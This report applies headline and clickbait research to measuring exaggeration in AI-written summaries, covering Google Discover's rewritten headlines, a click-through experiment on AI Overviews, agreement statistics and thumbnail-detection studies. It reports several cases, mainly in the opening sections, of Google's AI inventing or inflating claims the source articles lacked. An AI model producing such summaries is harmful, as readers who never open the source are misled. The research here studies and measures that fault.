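# Measuring exaggeration in AI-written summaries with methods from headline and clickbait research

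## What headlines, thumbnails and AI summaries have in common

A headline, the preview line under a link, the thumbnail on a video and the summary at the top of a search page each represent something longer. Researchers have long measured how far headlines, press releases and similar short texts depart from the works they describe. Language models, the AI systems that write the text in chatbots and search engines, now produce short versions of articles, studies and web pages on a vast scale, and researchers may be able to use the older methods to assess those too. In this report, a *teaser* is a short text or image that appears before a longer work and represents it. The *source text* is that longer work, and anyone can check a teaser or summary against it.

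### Google's AI-written headlines

In late 2025 Google began putting AI-written headlines on stories in Discover, a personalised feed on many Android phones. One story, from the technology site Ars Technica, was about a console-style PC from the games company Valve. Its original headline was "Valve's Steam Machine looks like a console, but don't expect it to be priced ...". Google changed this to "Steam Machine price revealed". The story gave no price, as Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) pointed out. Valve announced one only later, starting at $1,049 according to the games site 80 Level.

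Google told The Verge, the news site that had spotted the practice, that this was "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users" which changed "the placement of existing headlines". Google did not mention new wording in the quoted statement. Publishers were also annoyed because, as PC Gamer's *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours* explained, Google tells sites not to write "release date revealed" over an article that reveals no release date, and sites that ignore the rule risk a lower ranking. Google had also put its notice that AI wrote the headline behind a "See more" button, so readers would probably blame the publisher.

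By January 2026 Google had made the experiment a permanent feature, saying that it "performs well for user satisfaction", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’*. Google argued that the AI headline covers a topic that several sites have reported and "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline". Google has a point, since the cards carry up to three outlets' icons and a label such as "Android Authority +11", and tapping the headline opens an AI summary. But the large picture comes from one outlet and links straight to that outlet's story, as Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explained. The cards also look much like ordinary news items. In February, Google (2026) announced in *Google's February 2026 Discover Core Update* that it was "reducing sensational content and clickbait" in the same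 feed.

The Verge then reported in March 2026 that it had found rewritten headlines in Google's ordinary search results. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* compares this test with Google's earlier title changes. Google has altered page titles in search for years, including 61% of the more than 80,000 titles in one analysis, but its older rule-based system takes its wording from elements already on the page. The test produced "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again", a phrase that appeared nowhere in the article. Google replied that the model had used text on the page and that the company had no plans to roll the feature out, according to CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026).

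Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* that Google had begun sporadically replacing publishers' links in Discover with AI-written posts of about two sentences, and that these had reached the UK. One post grouped 14 publishers' stories about Jennifer Lopez at an Ariana Grande concert. Some were about her outfit, others about a dig at Ben Affleck or her relationship with her daughter, and the summary did not fit them all. In October, Google was advertising jobs on teams that generate AI content for Discover (Southern, 2026, *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover*). That same month, it was telling other sites to check AI-written content, including titles, by hand before publishing (Southern, 2026, *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*).

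*Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026), published on 30 November, describes an internal Google roadmap for an AI-driven version of Discover that could brief users on events no publisher has covered. Such a summary would have no source article, so any method that compares a short text with a longer one would need something else to compare it with.

### Fidelity and warrant

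A short text can be judged on its fidelity and its warrant. *Fidelity* is agreement between a summary and its source text, whether or not the source is right. *Warrant* is whether the underlying evidence justifies a claim, whatever the source text says. Suppose a press release announces that coffee prevents dementia, based on a survey that only found less dementia among coffee drinkers. A summary that repeats the announcement has perfect fidelity but poor warrant. Changing the claim to "coffee drinkers had less dementia" would improve the summary's warrant but reduce its fidelity.

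Truth is separate from both fidelity and warrant. "Steam Machine price revealed" became true on the day Valve announced its prices, but it is still an unfaithful headline for the Ars Technica story. Fidelity is the easiest of the three to measure because the rater needs only the two texts, whereas judging warrant means going back to the data.

### Four ways to mislead

Journalists picked the few Google cases because they were bad, so we cannot use them to estimate how often AI headlines go wrong. The cases do show that "misleading" covers several different faults.

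Clickbait got its name from withholding information. Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Spanish for "Saved You a Click"), define it as a technique for writing headlines and teasers that "deliberately omit part of the information" to raise curiosity and win the click. People labelling headlines can't know the writer's intent, so the paper's working rule drops the word "deliberately" and counts a teaser as clickbait if it leaves out something that the context doesn't make obvious. A headline from June 2020 about an unnamed golfer who tested positive for coronavirus at a tournament does not count, because the first such case was itself the news. A November headline about an unnamed Real Madrid player does count, because by then matches went ahead anyway and readers wanted to know which player would miss this one.

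Mordecki and colleagues mainly argue that clickbait and sensationalism are different things, which earlier researchers had treated as one. A headline about a crocodile that ate two sharks on an Australian beach is sensational but withholds nothing, so it is not clickbait. A headline inviting readers to "find out here" the day's price of the unofficial dollar in Argentina is clickbait about a dry fact, which the article supplied (145 pesos). Clickbait also appears in reputable papers and on hard news, such as the text of Evo Morales's resignation letter. Mordecki and colleagues concede that an exaggerated adjective sometimes creates the curiosity, as when a headline calls a space hurricane "spectacular" without hinting why. Still, if they are right, a clickbait score does not measure exaggeration, since a completely accurate headline can score high and a wildly exaggerated one can score zero.

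*Exaggeration* means a claim in the short text that is stronger or broader than the corresponding claim in the source text. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* gives a clear example. The original headline said that one AMD graphics card had outsold Nvidia's entire RTX 50 series at a popular German retailer. Google's AI changed this to "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", which leaves out the retailer and the sales and so turns one card's result at one shop into a general win for AMD over Nvidia.

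Stressing a minor point is harder to catch, since every word may be accurate. A Verge writer tried an AI tool marketed as a way to "cheat on everything", and reported in the headline that "it didn't help me cheat on anything". Google's search results shortened the headline to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", keeping the product's slogan but leaving out the writer's verdict. In a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, The Verge complained that the result almost reads as an endorsement of a product the site does not recommend.

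The last type is inventing, where the short text contains a claim that the source text contradicts or lacks. Tom's Hardware reported on a customer who cancelled an order for a graphics card but received the card from Amazon anyway. Discover titled the story "Free GPU & Amazon Scams", although 9to5Google noted that it contains no Amazon scams. According to CJR, Discover also put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a PCMag article that had reported the opposite.

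One headline can have more than one of these faults. "Steam Machine price revealed" contains an invented fact, and it also withholds information, because readers have to tap to look for the price. A rater who has to pick a single label for it will record only one of the two faults. Raters who know some of the day's news can mostly spot withholding from the teaser alone, but they have to read the article to find the other faults.

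### A door to the article, or a replacement for it

Most people who see a headline or an AI summary never open the full text, so many of them learn only what the headline or summary contains. By one count, as much as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

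A publisher writes a headline to bring people to the article, whereas Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with many search results, often answer the question on the search page. There is now experimental evidence that they keep people from clicking through to websites.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install an extension in their desktop Chrome browser. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview before they could see it and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. (The rest used a separate chatbot-style search page, but so many dropped out that Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory.) Over two weeks, the two main groups made 70,132 searches, and Google had an Overview to show for about 42% of them. On those searches,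 people who saw the Overview made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people who didn't see it. They clicked on no outside website in 72% of these searches with the Overview and 54% without it.

Two checks support reading this as cause and effect. When Google had no Overview to show, the extension changed nothing, and the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66). Also, over 95% of participants either noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure. Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page, but Google chooses where to place them, so the type of question may explain part of that. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) cite the 38% figure in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, an audit that also found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of 98,020 claims. Agarwal and Sen later put the drop at 39.8% and added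 that links inside the Overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks.

The experiment counted clicks, so it doesn't show whether the people who stayed on the page read the Overview carefully or believed it. Its results still affect which of the four faults matter. Someone who taps "Steam Machine price revealed" can discover within a minute that there is no price, but someone who reads a wrong or inflated sentence in an Overview will usually not open the page that would correct it. Withholding information serves little purpose when the summary is all that people are meant to read, so a scale that rates only curiosity would probably pass many AI summaries whatever their other faults. Exaggeration, misplaced stress and invention still matter in summaries.

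### Three statistics

Studies of headlines and summaries report their results in a few standard forms, and the same experiment shows how easily one of them misleads.

An *odds ratio* compares the odds of something in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With an AI Overview, 72% of searches ended without a click and 28% did not, so the odds were 72 to 28, or about 2.6. Without one, they were 54 to 46, or about 1.2. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or about 2.2. But searches with an AI Overview were only 1.33 times as likely to end without a click (72 divided by 54), so although the odds ratio is correct, reporting it as "more than twice as likely" is an exaggeration. The two ratios are nearly equal when the event is rare. For chances of 2% and 1%, the odds ratio is 2.02 and the plain ratio is 2.

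A *confidence interval* shows how far chance in sampling could have moved a result. If a checker draws 100 AI summaries at random and finds that 20 exaggerate, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals made this way would contain the true rate. With 1,000 summaries and the same rate, the interval narrows to about 18% to 23%. These intervals assume that the items are independent. Agarwal and Sen had 70,132 searches from 770 people, and they widened their margins of error because one person's searches resemble each other. Fifty summaries of the same article are not independent either. If the interval for an odds ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

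*Coder agreement* is how consistently independent raters give the same item the same label, corrected for chance. If two raters each call 10 of 100 headlines clickbait, they might agree on 90 of the 100, but raters assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on 82 on average. The usual measure, kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance (90 minus 82) by the most there could have been (100 minus 82), which gives 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

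Mordecki and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more raters. Their three raters reached 0.825 on 3,500 Spanish-language news tweets, compared with 0.36 to 0.73 in earlier clickbait studies. They attribute the higher agreement to their narrower definition, which is plausible, but two of the raters also wrote the paper, and all three had discussed their disagreements on a first batch of 100. Outside raters with only the written rules might agree less.

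## Rating clickbait headlines and misleading thumbnails

The easiest way to grade a teaser is to show it to a few people without the article, ask how much it seems like clickbait, and average their answers. The best-known ratings of this kind come from the Clickbait Challenge 2017, a contest to write programs that could predict them. *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018) describes the contest, and *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter* (Potthast, Gollub and colleagues, 2018) explains how the ratings were collected.

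### Clickbait strength on a scale from 0 to 1

The dataset contains 38,517 tweets that 27 large English-language news publishers posted over five months, with at most ten per publisher per day. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, rated each tweet as "not", "slightly", "considerably" or "heavily" clickbaiting. Webis, the research group that publishes the data, converts these ratings to 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1. A tweet rated 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.66 and 1 has an average clickbait strength of about 0.46.

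Potthast and colleagues paid workers one cent per tweet, and many workers were careless. The researchers put two tweets with known answers into every batch of ten, which exposed people who always chose one end of the scale, and they rejected 35.9% of more than 600,000 ratings. In trial runs, workers had mistaken gossip for clickbait and overlooked pictures that showed the missing information, so the final instructions warned against both mistakes.

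Even after this cleaning, the raters often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.21 on the four-step scale and 0.36 after the researchers merged the two lower steps and the two upper ones. Potthast and colleagues argue that some disagreement is real, because the same teaser tempts one person but not another, and they see this as a reason to average several opinions. They also found that the finer scale hardly reduced agreement. In a pilot with ten raters per tweet, 85% of raters on average sided with the majority on a yes-or-no question, and 84% did when the researchers reduced four-step answers to two. An average of five such ratings is still unstable, since one person switching from "not" to "heavily" moves it by 0.2.

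Each program in the contest had to give every tweet a number from 0 to 1. The organisers then calculated its mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of tweets, pᵢ is the program's number for tweet i, and rᵢ is the raters' average for it. A program that gave the tweet above 0.60 would miss by 0.14, which adds about 0.02 to the sum. Because the misses are squared, one large miss adds more than several small ones with the same total. The winner scored 0.033, a typical miss of about 0.18, or roughly half a step on the scale. Giving every tweet the same average score would have scored 0.0735, and five of the 13 entries did worse.

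The winning program used only the text of the tweet. Potthast and Hagen report that the best entry that also used the linked article scored 0.036. The article may have helped little because the raters were judging tweets, and whether a tweet seems like clickbait depends mostly on its wording.

### Pronouns, question marks and other cues

One such wording is *forward reference*, which points to something that only the article will identify, as in "This is why you should read this article". In *Click bait*, Blom and Hansen (2015) looked for it in 100,000 headlines from ten Danish news sites and linked its frequent use to commercial pressure and a tabloid style.

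Pronouns and words like "this" make forward reference possible, and they are common in clickbait in other languages too. Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025) collected 2,907 Croatian headlines from 2000 to 2024 for *What Makes You CLIC*. Determiners (such as "this" and "which") were 2.3 times as frequent in clickbait as in the other headlines, and pronouns were 1.9 times as frequent. Names and numbers were more frequent in the other headlines, and interjections appeared only in clickbait.

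A single cue can be quite reliable when it appears. Mordecki and colleagues tried labeling a teaser in their Spanish news tweets as clickbait whenever it contained a question mark. Of the teasers this rule flagged, 93% were clickbait (its *precision*), but it found only 26% of all the clickbait (its *recall*). Researchers often combine the two in an *F1 score*, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The rule's F1 score is 0.41, and a perfect detector would score 1.

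GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored only 0.37 on the same test. But its prompt included just the question of whether the headline was clickbait, without the raters' definition, which covered withheld information and not sensationalism. A much smaller Spanish language model, which Mordecki and colleagues trained on 2,100 of their labelled tweets, scored 0.84.

The Croatian results were similar. BERTić, a small model for South Slavic languages, reached 0.78 after training on the labelled headlines. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, scored 0.60 with only an instruction in English and 0.68 with worked examples. Adding a definition of clickbait without the examples lowered its score to 0.43, possibly because the volunteers' sense of clickbait was looser than the definition.

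The language models' mistakes in the Croatian study are more relevant here than their scores. The models repeatedly labelled "Sensation: Niko Kovač new Bayern coach" and "Iraq: five American soldiers killed in 24 hours" as clickbait, though the raters had accepted both as ordinary news. They also repeatedly missed "He didn't need an editor. He knew everything about writing", which leaves out who the man is. The headlines they wrongly flagged had the exclamation marks, numbers or strong words common in clickbait, while the one they missed was calmly worded.

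In *Clickbait detection*, Kuntur, Ningrum and colleagues (2026) score headlines from 0 to 1 on "baitness" and "informativeness". Baitness rises with emotional wording, unusual punctuation, capitals and stock bait phrases. Informativeness rises with numbers, length and a high share of content words, and falls with vague expressions. "You Won't Believe What This Celebrity Did!" gets 0.82 for baitness and 0.18 for informativeness, while "Study Finds 23% Increase in Solar Adoption Across Europe" gets 0.21 and 0.79. Their program combines these scores with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the headline's meaning, and reaches F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.86 depending on the classifier. They designed it for speed, but computing the embeddings still took about a third of a second per headline.

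The informativeness score doesn't depend on whether the number in a headline is correct. The solar headline would still score 0.79 if the study had found a 3% increase.

### Different definitions, different counts

Majority vote classed 24% of the tweets in the 2017 contest as clickbait. The share was 53% in the Croatian set and about 29% in the Spanish test set, as inferred from the published scores. The three sets define clickbait very differently, but that can explain only part of the gap, because they also cover different countries, years and publishers.

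Potthast and colleagues considered defining clickbait by how it arises, what its writer intends, what it does to readers or how readers perceive it. They chose perception because nobody can prove a journalist's intentions. Their raters saw several everyday definitions and a few examples, then decided for themselves what counted as clickbait. "This will blow your mind" could earn a high rating for its hype. Mordecki and colleagues would judge it only by whether it leaves out something the reader doesn't already know.

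Raters can agree closely even without a good definition of clickbait. For some earlier datasets, researchers took clickbait from sites notorious for it and ordinary headlines from respected sites, and raters then confirmed the labels with kappas of about 0.8. Potthast and colleagues distrust these figures because the two groups of headlines already looked different before anyone rated them. A program trained on such data can also score well by recognising BuzzFeed's style. Some early papers reported F1 scores of around 0.95 on datasets of this sort.

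### Deciding whether a thumbnail misleads

For thumbnails, researchers usually define clickbait by comparing the picture with the video. *CHECKER* (Xie, Le and Lee, 2021) calls a thumbnail clickbait if it is "inconsistent with the gist" of its video. Five crowd workers looked at each thumbnail and title, watched at least a minute of the video, and judged whether they matched. Of the 787 YouTube videos the workers labelled, 248 had clickbait thumbnails.

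YouTube's policy is close to this definition. It forbids thumbnails that make viewers "think they're about to view something that's not in the video" (quoted in Naveed, Uzmi and Qazi, 2025). For *ThumbnailTruth*, Naveed, Uzmi and Qazi collected 3,200 videos from eight countries by searching for popular terms and following YouTube's recommendations. Typical misleading thumbnails showed celebrities in jail or hospital with invented speech bubbles, merged people with animals, or announced a divorce that the video never confirmed.

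*Separating Clicks from Baits* (Naveed, Pervez and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same videos, describes the rating in more detail. Two people watched videos of under five minutes in full and skimmed the beginning, middle and end of longer ones, spending six or seven minutes on each. Under their codebook, exaggeration, false promises and a mismatch of theme counted as misleading, but minor exaggeration did not if the thumbnail fitted the main topic. This exception is sensible for a platform deciding what to take down, but it is a serious drawback for measuring exaggeration, because a mildly inflated thumbnail gets the same label as an accurate one.

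The two raters reached a kappa of 0.96, but one of them had helped to gather the videos, with a quota of 200 misleading and 200 honest ones from each country, and so may have remembered which were which. The researchers then dropped every video on which the raters disagreed, so the hardest cases are missing from the set. After they also removed videos that were no longer available or failed in processing, 2,843 remained, of which 1,359 had misleading thumbnails. Islam, Jubaer and colleagues (2026) kept the videos their raters disagreed on in *YTClickbait21K* and labeled them by majority vote. With three raters per video, they reached a kappa of about 0.65 on 21,238 videos, which is probably closer to what most projects should expect.

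### What to compare the picture with

Watching videos is slow, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. In *The good, the bad and the bait*, Zannettou, Chatzis and colleagues (2018) collected data on 206,000 YouTube videos and trained a model from a small number of labels. They also found that YouTube's recommendations did not account for clickbait. According to Xie and colleagues, each video's label came from its channel, so every video on a "clickbait channel" counted as clickbait.

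Channel labels are only a rough guide to which thumbnails are clickbait. In *CHECKER*, crowd workers judged 195 of 390 thumbnails from channels labelled as clickbait to be clickbait, compared with 53 of 397 from the other channels. Gamage, Labib and colleagues (2021), in *Baitradar*, reported 98% accuracy on 1,400 videos with a program that combined the title, thumbnail, tags, transcript, comments and viewing statistics. But Islam and colleagues point out that it used the channel labels from the earlier project, so it may have learned partly to recognise channels.

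Viewers' comments can also help identify clickbait videos, because people who feel tricked sometimes complain. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Reliable Online Clickbait Video Detection*, built a detector that relies mainly on comments, so it doesn't have to analyse the video. However, this approach only works after some viewers have been misled. Many of them also leave without commenting, and Xie and colleagues treat an unusually low number of comments per view as a warning sign.

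Frames from the video are more direct evidence. Xie and colleagues convert the thumbnail and each frame into short codes that stay similar when two images look alike. They count the differences between the thumbnail's code and each frame's code, and keep the smallest count:

d = min over all frames n of ‖h(thumbnail) − h(frame n)‖₁

Here h is the function that produces the code, and the double bars with the small 1 mean adding up the differences position by position. A small d means that the thumbnail closely resembles something in the video, which is evidence that it is honest. A rule based on the thumbnail could only clear videos, not flag them. It applied to 13% of the labelled videos and was right for 92% of those.

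A thumbnail can mislead even when it is a real frame from the video. For example, a thumbnail of flames could come from a cooking video that shows a small kitchen fire for two seconds. An AI summary can mislead in the same way by copying a sentence word for word from a minor paragraph.

A program also needs a video's content to judge what the video is mainly about. *Clickbait in YouTube Prevention, Detection and Analysis of the Bait* (2021) describes a detector that uses the video, audio, title and thumbnail, but not comments or likes. Naveed and colleagues instead give a language model the thumbnail, the subtitles and an AI-written, scene-by-scene description of the video. They ask the model to compare the thumbnail with the content, look for exaggeration and false promises, choose "Misleading" or "Not Misleading", and explain its choice.

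They leave out titles because deceptive ones were rare in their data. They also cite a small earlier study in which nine of 87 apparently honest videos had titles that looked like clickbait. None of the nine proved misleading when someone watched the video.

One video, a Photoshop lesson on making a poster of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, shows why the description helps. Its thumbnail was a picture of Ronaldo and its subtitles were sparse, so the models called the thumbnail misleading until the description explained what was happening in the video. But the descriptions also have gaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote its own descriptions from 20 evenly spaced frames, or about one every 35 seconds in a video of average length.

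### How well models judge thumbnails

Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly labeled 93.8% of the videos when its instructions included two similar videos with their correct labels. Three other commercial models got between 79% and 85%, and the two open models got 67% and 74%. These models are now old, so newer ones would probably do better.

More surprisingly, Claude's accuracy barely fell when Naveed and colleagues removed parts of the input. Without worked examples, it was right 89.2% of the time with the thumbnail, subtitles and description, and 87.8% of the time with the thumbnail alone, although the second figure leaves out some cases in which it refused to answer. The model could usually tell that a thumbnail was misleading without any information about the video. Naveed and colleagues treat the thumbnail-only version as the weakest, and it did miss more of the misleading thumbnails, but the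 small difference in accuracy suggests that most misleading thumbnails in this collection look fake. A plausible picture of something that never happens in the video would be much harder to catch from the thumbnail alone.

Claude did far worse on the 197 test videos from *CHECKER*, with an F1 score of 0.723, than on Naveed and colleagues' own videos, where it scored between 0.87 and 0.95 depending on the category. The older CHECKER program, which uses only the thumbnail and title, scored almost the same as Claude on the CHECKER videos, at 0.715. Naveed and colleagues caution that CHECKER's reliance on crowd workers' labels limits comparisons between results. A likely reason Claude scored higher on their own collection is that it contains only videos on which both raters agreed.

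People did poorly too, with 71.6% accuracy, but the comparison is unfair to them. The five volunteers read subtitles and descriptions instead of watching the videos, and took about half an hour for 50 videos, or roughly 36 seconds each. The original raters had spent more than six minutes on each video.

Some of the models' errors came from not recognising famous people. For example, GPT-4o failed to identify Lionel Messi in a fabricated picture. All the commercial models also had trouble with thumbnails that advertised a full film when the video was only a slideshow or had an unrelated voice-over. Detecting this mismatch requires noticing what the video lacks, which a description of its contents may not make obvious.

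Accuracy on a collection that is half misleading also overstates how reliable a detector would be where misleading thumbnails are rarer. Claude wrongly flagged about 7% of the honest thumbnails and caught roughly 94% of the misleading ones. If only 50 of every 1,000 new thumbnails were misleading, the model would catch 47 of them but also flag about 66 honest ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. Naveed and colleagues sensibly suggest that a person should review flagged thumbnails before YouTube acts on them.

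YouTube uses viewers' reports and automatic detection to find misleading thumbnails, and it can remove them or, in severe cases, close the channel. Yet only 65 videos disappeared from the collection over seven weeks, and the misleading videos in it had been online for 442 days on average. Naveed and colleagues conclude that enforcement is inefficient. Some of the 65 may have disappeared for unrelated reasons, which would mean enforcement was even weaker.

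### A sober error and a lively truth

The following example is invented. A trial of 240 adults with mild insomnia finds that those who took an evening walk fell asleep nine minutes sooner than those who didn't, but slept no longer overall. Two AI systems summarise the article about it:

- "In a trial of 240 adults with mild insomnia, evening walks lengthened sleep by nine minutes a night."
- "Can't sleep? This might surprise you: a walk can help! In one trial, people with mild insomnia who took one in the evening dropped off nine minutes sooner, though they slept no longer."

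The first summary is wrong, because the walkers did not sleep longer. But it is calm and dense, with exact figures, so a score like the one Kuntur and colleagues use would probably rate it low on baitness and high on informativeness. The second summary is right about the result, but it would look much more like clickbait because it has a question, an exclamation mark, a forward reference and a stock phrase. Correcting the first summary to "helped people fall asleep nine minutes sooner" would hardly change its score, because the style would stay the same.

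Mordecki and colleagues do not count a teaser as clickbait if it answers its own question. The second summary does so at once, so it would no longer count as clickbait under their definition. But the first summary would not count either, since it leaves no obvious gap for the reader to wonder about.

Google's headline for the Ars Technica story is a real case of the same kind. "Steam Machine price revealed" names the product and contains no question, pronoun or exclamation mark. The publisher's accurate original included the phrase "don't expect it to be priced like one", which is livelier and addresses readers directly. Google's version would probably do better on a score based on such cues.

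Potthast and colleagues describe the ideal teaser, from a reader's point of view, as a self-contained summary. Most AI summaries are meant to be self-contained, so nearly all of them would probably score close to 0 on the clickbait scale.

Style scores could still help a checker decide which texts to check first, because they take little effort to produce and need no source text. That would work only if lively AI summaries contain more errors than sober ones, which the headline and thumbnail studies don't test. A checker could find out by drawing 200 summaries with high scores and 200 with low scores, and comparing all 400 with their sources. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second contained errors, the checker should spend more time on the high scorers, while still sampling the others. If the two rates were about equal, choosing summaries at random would work just as well.

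The scores are more directly useful for AI-written headlines that still lead to an article, as in Google Discover. A researcher could score the publisher's headline and the AI version to see whether the rewriting made the headline more like clickbait.

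## Checking a headline or summary against its source text

The wording of a headline can change how serious a language model judges an event to be. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, gave four Chinese models differently worded headlines about the same events and asked how severe each event was. Emotional wording raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive wording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. Ratings from a small group of people shifted in the same directions. When the models also received the article, the bias shrank by 54% to 80%.

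Most methods that use the source text follow one procedure. A checker splits the short text into claims, looks for the passages in the source text that deal with each claim, and labels the claim supported, contradicted or absent. Contradicted and absent claims are both *unsupported*. The *support rate* is the share of claims that pass:

support rate = supported claims ÷ all claims checked

If an AI summary makes 12 claims, and the source text supports nine, contradicts one and doesn't mention the other two, its support rate is 75%. A headline often makes only one claim, so its rate is usually 0% or 100%.

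### Judging headlines by hand

In 1980 the journalism researcher Marquez compared headlines with their articles and sorted them into accurate, ambiguous and misleading ones. Wei and Wan (2017) adopted these categories for Chinese news in *Learning to Identify Ambiguous and Misleading News Headlines*. An accurate headline means the same as the story, and a misleading one means something different. An ambiguous headline is less clear than the story, usually because it leaves out key information, so this category is close to clickbait. A headline can be both ambiguous and misleading.

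Wei and Wan recruited six students of Chinese to read 2,924 stories and their headlines, with at least three students labelling each. They classed 645 headlines (22%) as ambiguous. Wei and Wan excluded the 316 headlines on which students disagreed about whether the headline was misleading. The students agreed that 843 of the remaining 2,608 (32%) were misleading. The share in the full set could be from 29% to 40%, depending on how many of the disputed headlines were misleading.

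In one headline that Wei and Wan call misleading, Asian carp had become "the nightmare of America!" The story described carp multiplying because they had no natural predators. Wei and Wan count the word "nightmare" and the exclamation mark as exaggeration, though someone who fishes in the affected rivers might think the word was fair.

Disagreements of this kind are common. For *Perceptions and Corrections of Misleading News Headlines* (2024), three researchers read 60 articles and judged whether each headline was misleading. Eighteen headlines got a misleading rating from all three researchers, 27 from at least two, and 37 from at least one. These counts give a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.57, well below the 0.825 that Mordecki and colleagues reached for clickbait with a narrow definition. One headline said that "Amazon workers" were in tears after their boss laid everyone off. The workers drove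 for a separate company that delivers Amazon's parcels, so the rating depends on whether the rater thinks "Amazon workers" includes contractors.

A vague question makes the check harder. In a pilot for *Not all Fake News is Written* (2023), researchers asked crowd workers whether a headline represented its video, but the workers were confused about what "represented" meant. The researchers then asked narrower questions, such as whether the video justified the opinion in the headline. Santa Clara University's newsroom guidance, *Guardrails for News Headlining* (2025), similarly suggests that editors ask whether the headline implies cause and effect when the story does not.

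Scope also needs its own question. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact calls a headline an "edline" if it promises something the article doesn't contain. Full Fact's *The media must stop using misleading headlines* (2021) includes a Yorkshire Live headline that seemed to accuse every business in the district of Kirklees of poor hygiene. The article only listed the restaurants rated zero or one star for hygiene.

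Raters also need to know which text to use as the source. In *Media Representations of Genetic Discoveries*, Caulfield and Bubela asked three coders with scientific training to rate each headline's exaggeration twice, once against the newspaper article and once against the journal paper. If a headline is faithful to the article but exaggerates the paper, the exaggeration was already in the article. With a single rating, the coders could not have known whether an exaggeration came from the article or the headline writer.

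### One missing word

In 2013 the Express, a British newspaper, ran the headline "Air pollution now leading cause of lung cancer". The article quoted a scientist who had called outdoor air pollution "a leading environmental cause of cancer deaths". *Incongruent Headlines* (Chesney, Liakata and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to introduce *incongruent* headlines, which do not accurately represent their articles.

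The headline omits "environmental" and so ranks air pollution above smoking, although the scientist had compared it only with other environmental causes. Headlines also tend to drop "a" and "the", so readers will probably take "leading cause" to mean the single biggest one. The article even quoted another source who explained that other things, particularly smoking, affect the risk much more.

Clickbait detectors would probably miss a headline this sober. Chesney and colleagues also looked at data from the Fake News Challenge, a 2017 contest with about 50,000 pairs of headlines and articles. Each pair was labeled by whether the article agrees with the headline, disagrees with it, discusses the same topic or is unrelated. The unrelated pairs seem to come from shuffling headlines and articles at random, and newspapers rarely print such mismatches. "Disagrees" is too strong for most exaggerated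 headlines, since the article usually makes a weaker version of the same claim.

Some headlines are hard to label even with the article open. In 2017 Volvo announced that every car it launched from 2019 would have an electric motor, though many would also burn petrol or diesel. The Swedish business paper Dagens Industri wrongly reported that Volvo would stop developing cars with combustion engines. Reuters wrote that Volvo would "go all electric with new models from 2019". The announcement supports this claim if "all electric" means that every new model has an electric motor, but contradicts it if the phrase means that the cars run on electricity alone. A checker has to decide how most readers would understand the phrase before choosing a label.

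Chesney and colleagues suggest pulling the key claims or quotations out of the article and comparing those with the headline, since a whole article is too long and complex to compare with one line. They also suggest having a program write its best headline for the article and measuring how far the real headline differs from it, which only works if the program's headline is accurate.

### Making mismatched headlines by machine

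Detectors usually need many labelled examples, and reading thousands of articles is slow. Wei and Wan made do with a few thousand labels by designing measurements that compare the two texts. For each word in the headline except names, their program finds the most similar word in the article, then records the similarity of the headline's worst-matched word:

minSim = minimum over headline words i of (maximum over article words j of similarity(i, j))

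In the carp story, "nightmare" might well be that word. The program also counts names that appear in the headline but not in the article, and compares the emotional tone of the two.

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Incongruity Between News Headline and Body Text*, made their own examples instead. They collected over four million articles, nearly all those published in South Korea from January 2016 to October 2017. To make a mismatched pair, they kept an article's headline and inserted into its body one or more paragraphs from another article, sometimes on a similar topic. The inserted paragraphs made up less than half of the resulting text. For matching pairs, they used unaltered articles. This gave them 1.7 million training examples without labeling each one by hand, though people read a random sample of 1,000 to check the method.

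Their best program was right about 90% of the time on 100,000 test articles made in the same way. In one version, the program compares the headline with each paragraph separately, gives every paragraph a mismatch score from 0 to 1, and uses the highest as the score for the article:

article score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₚ)

Taking the highest score makes sense for finding a paragraph that does not belong, but it could also penalise an honest article with a long digression.

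Yoon and colleagues then ran the program on 232,261 real articles from early 2018. A random sample contained too few mismatched headlines to be useful, so they read only the articles with the highest scores. All of the top 25 had mismatched headlines, as did 82% of the top 250. These are good results for a screening tool, but they cover only about one article in a thousand, and nobody knows how many mismatched headlines the program missed among the rest.

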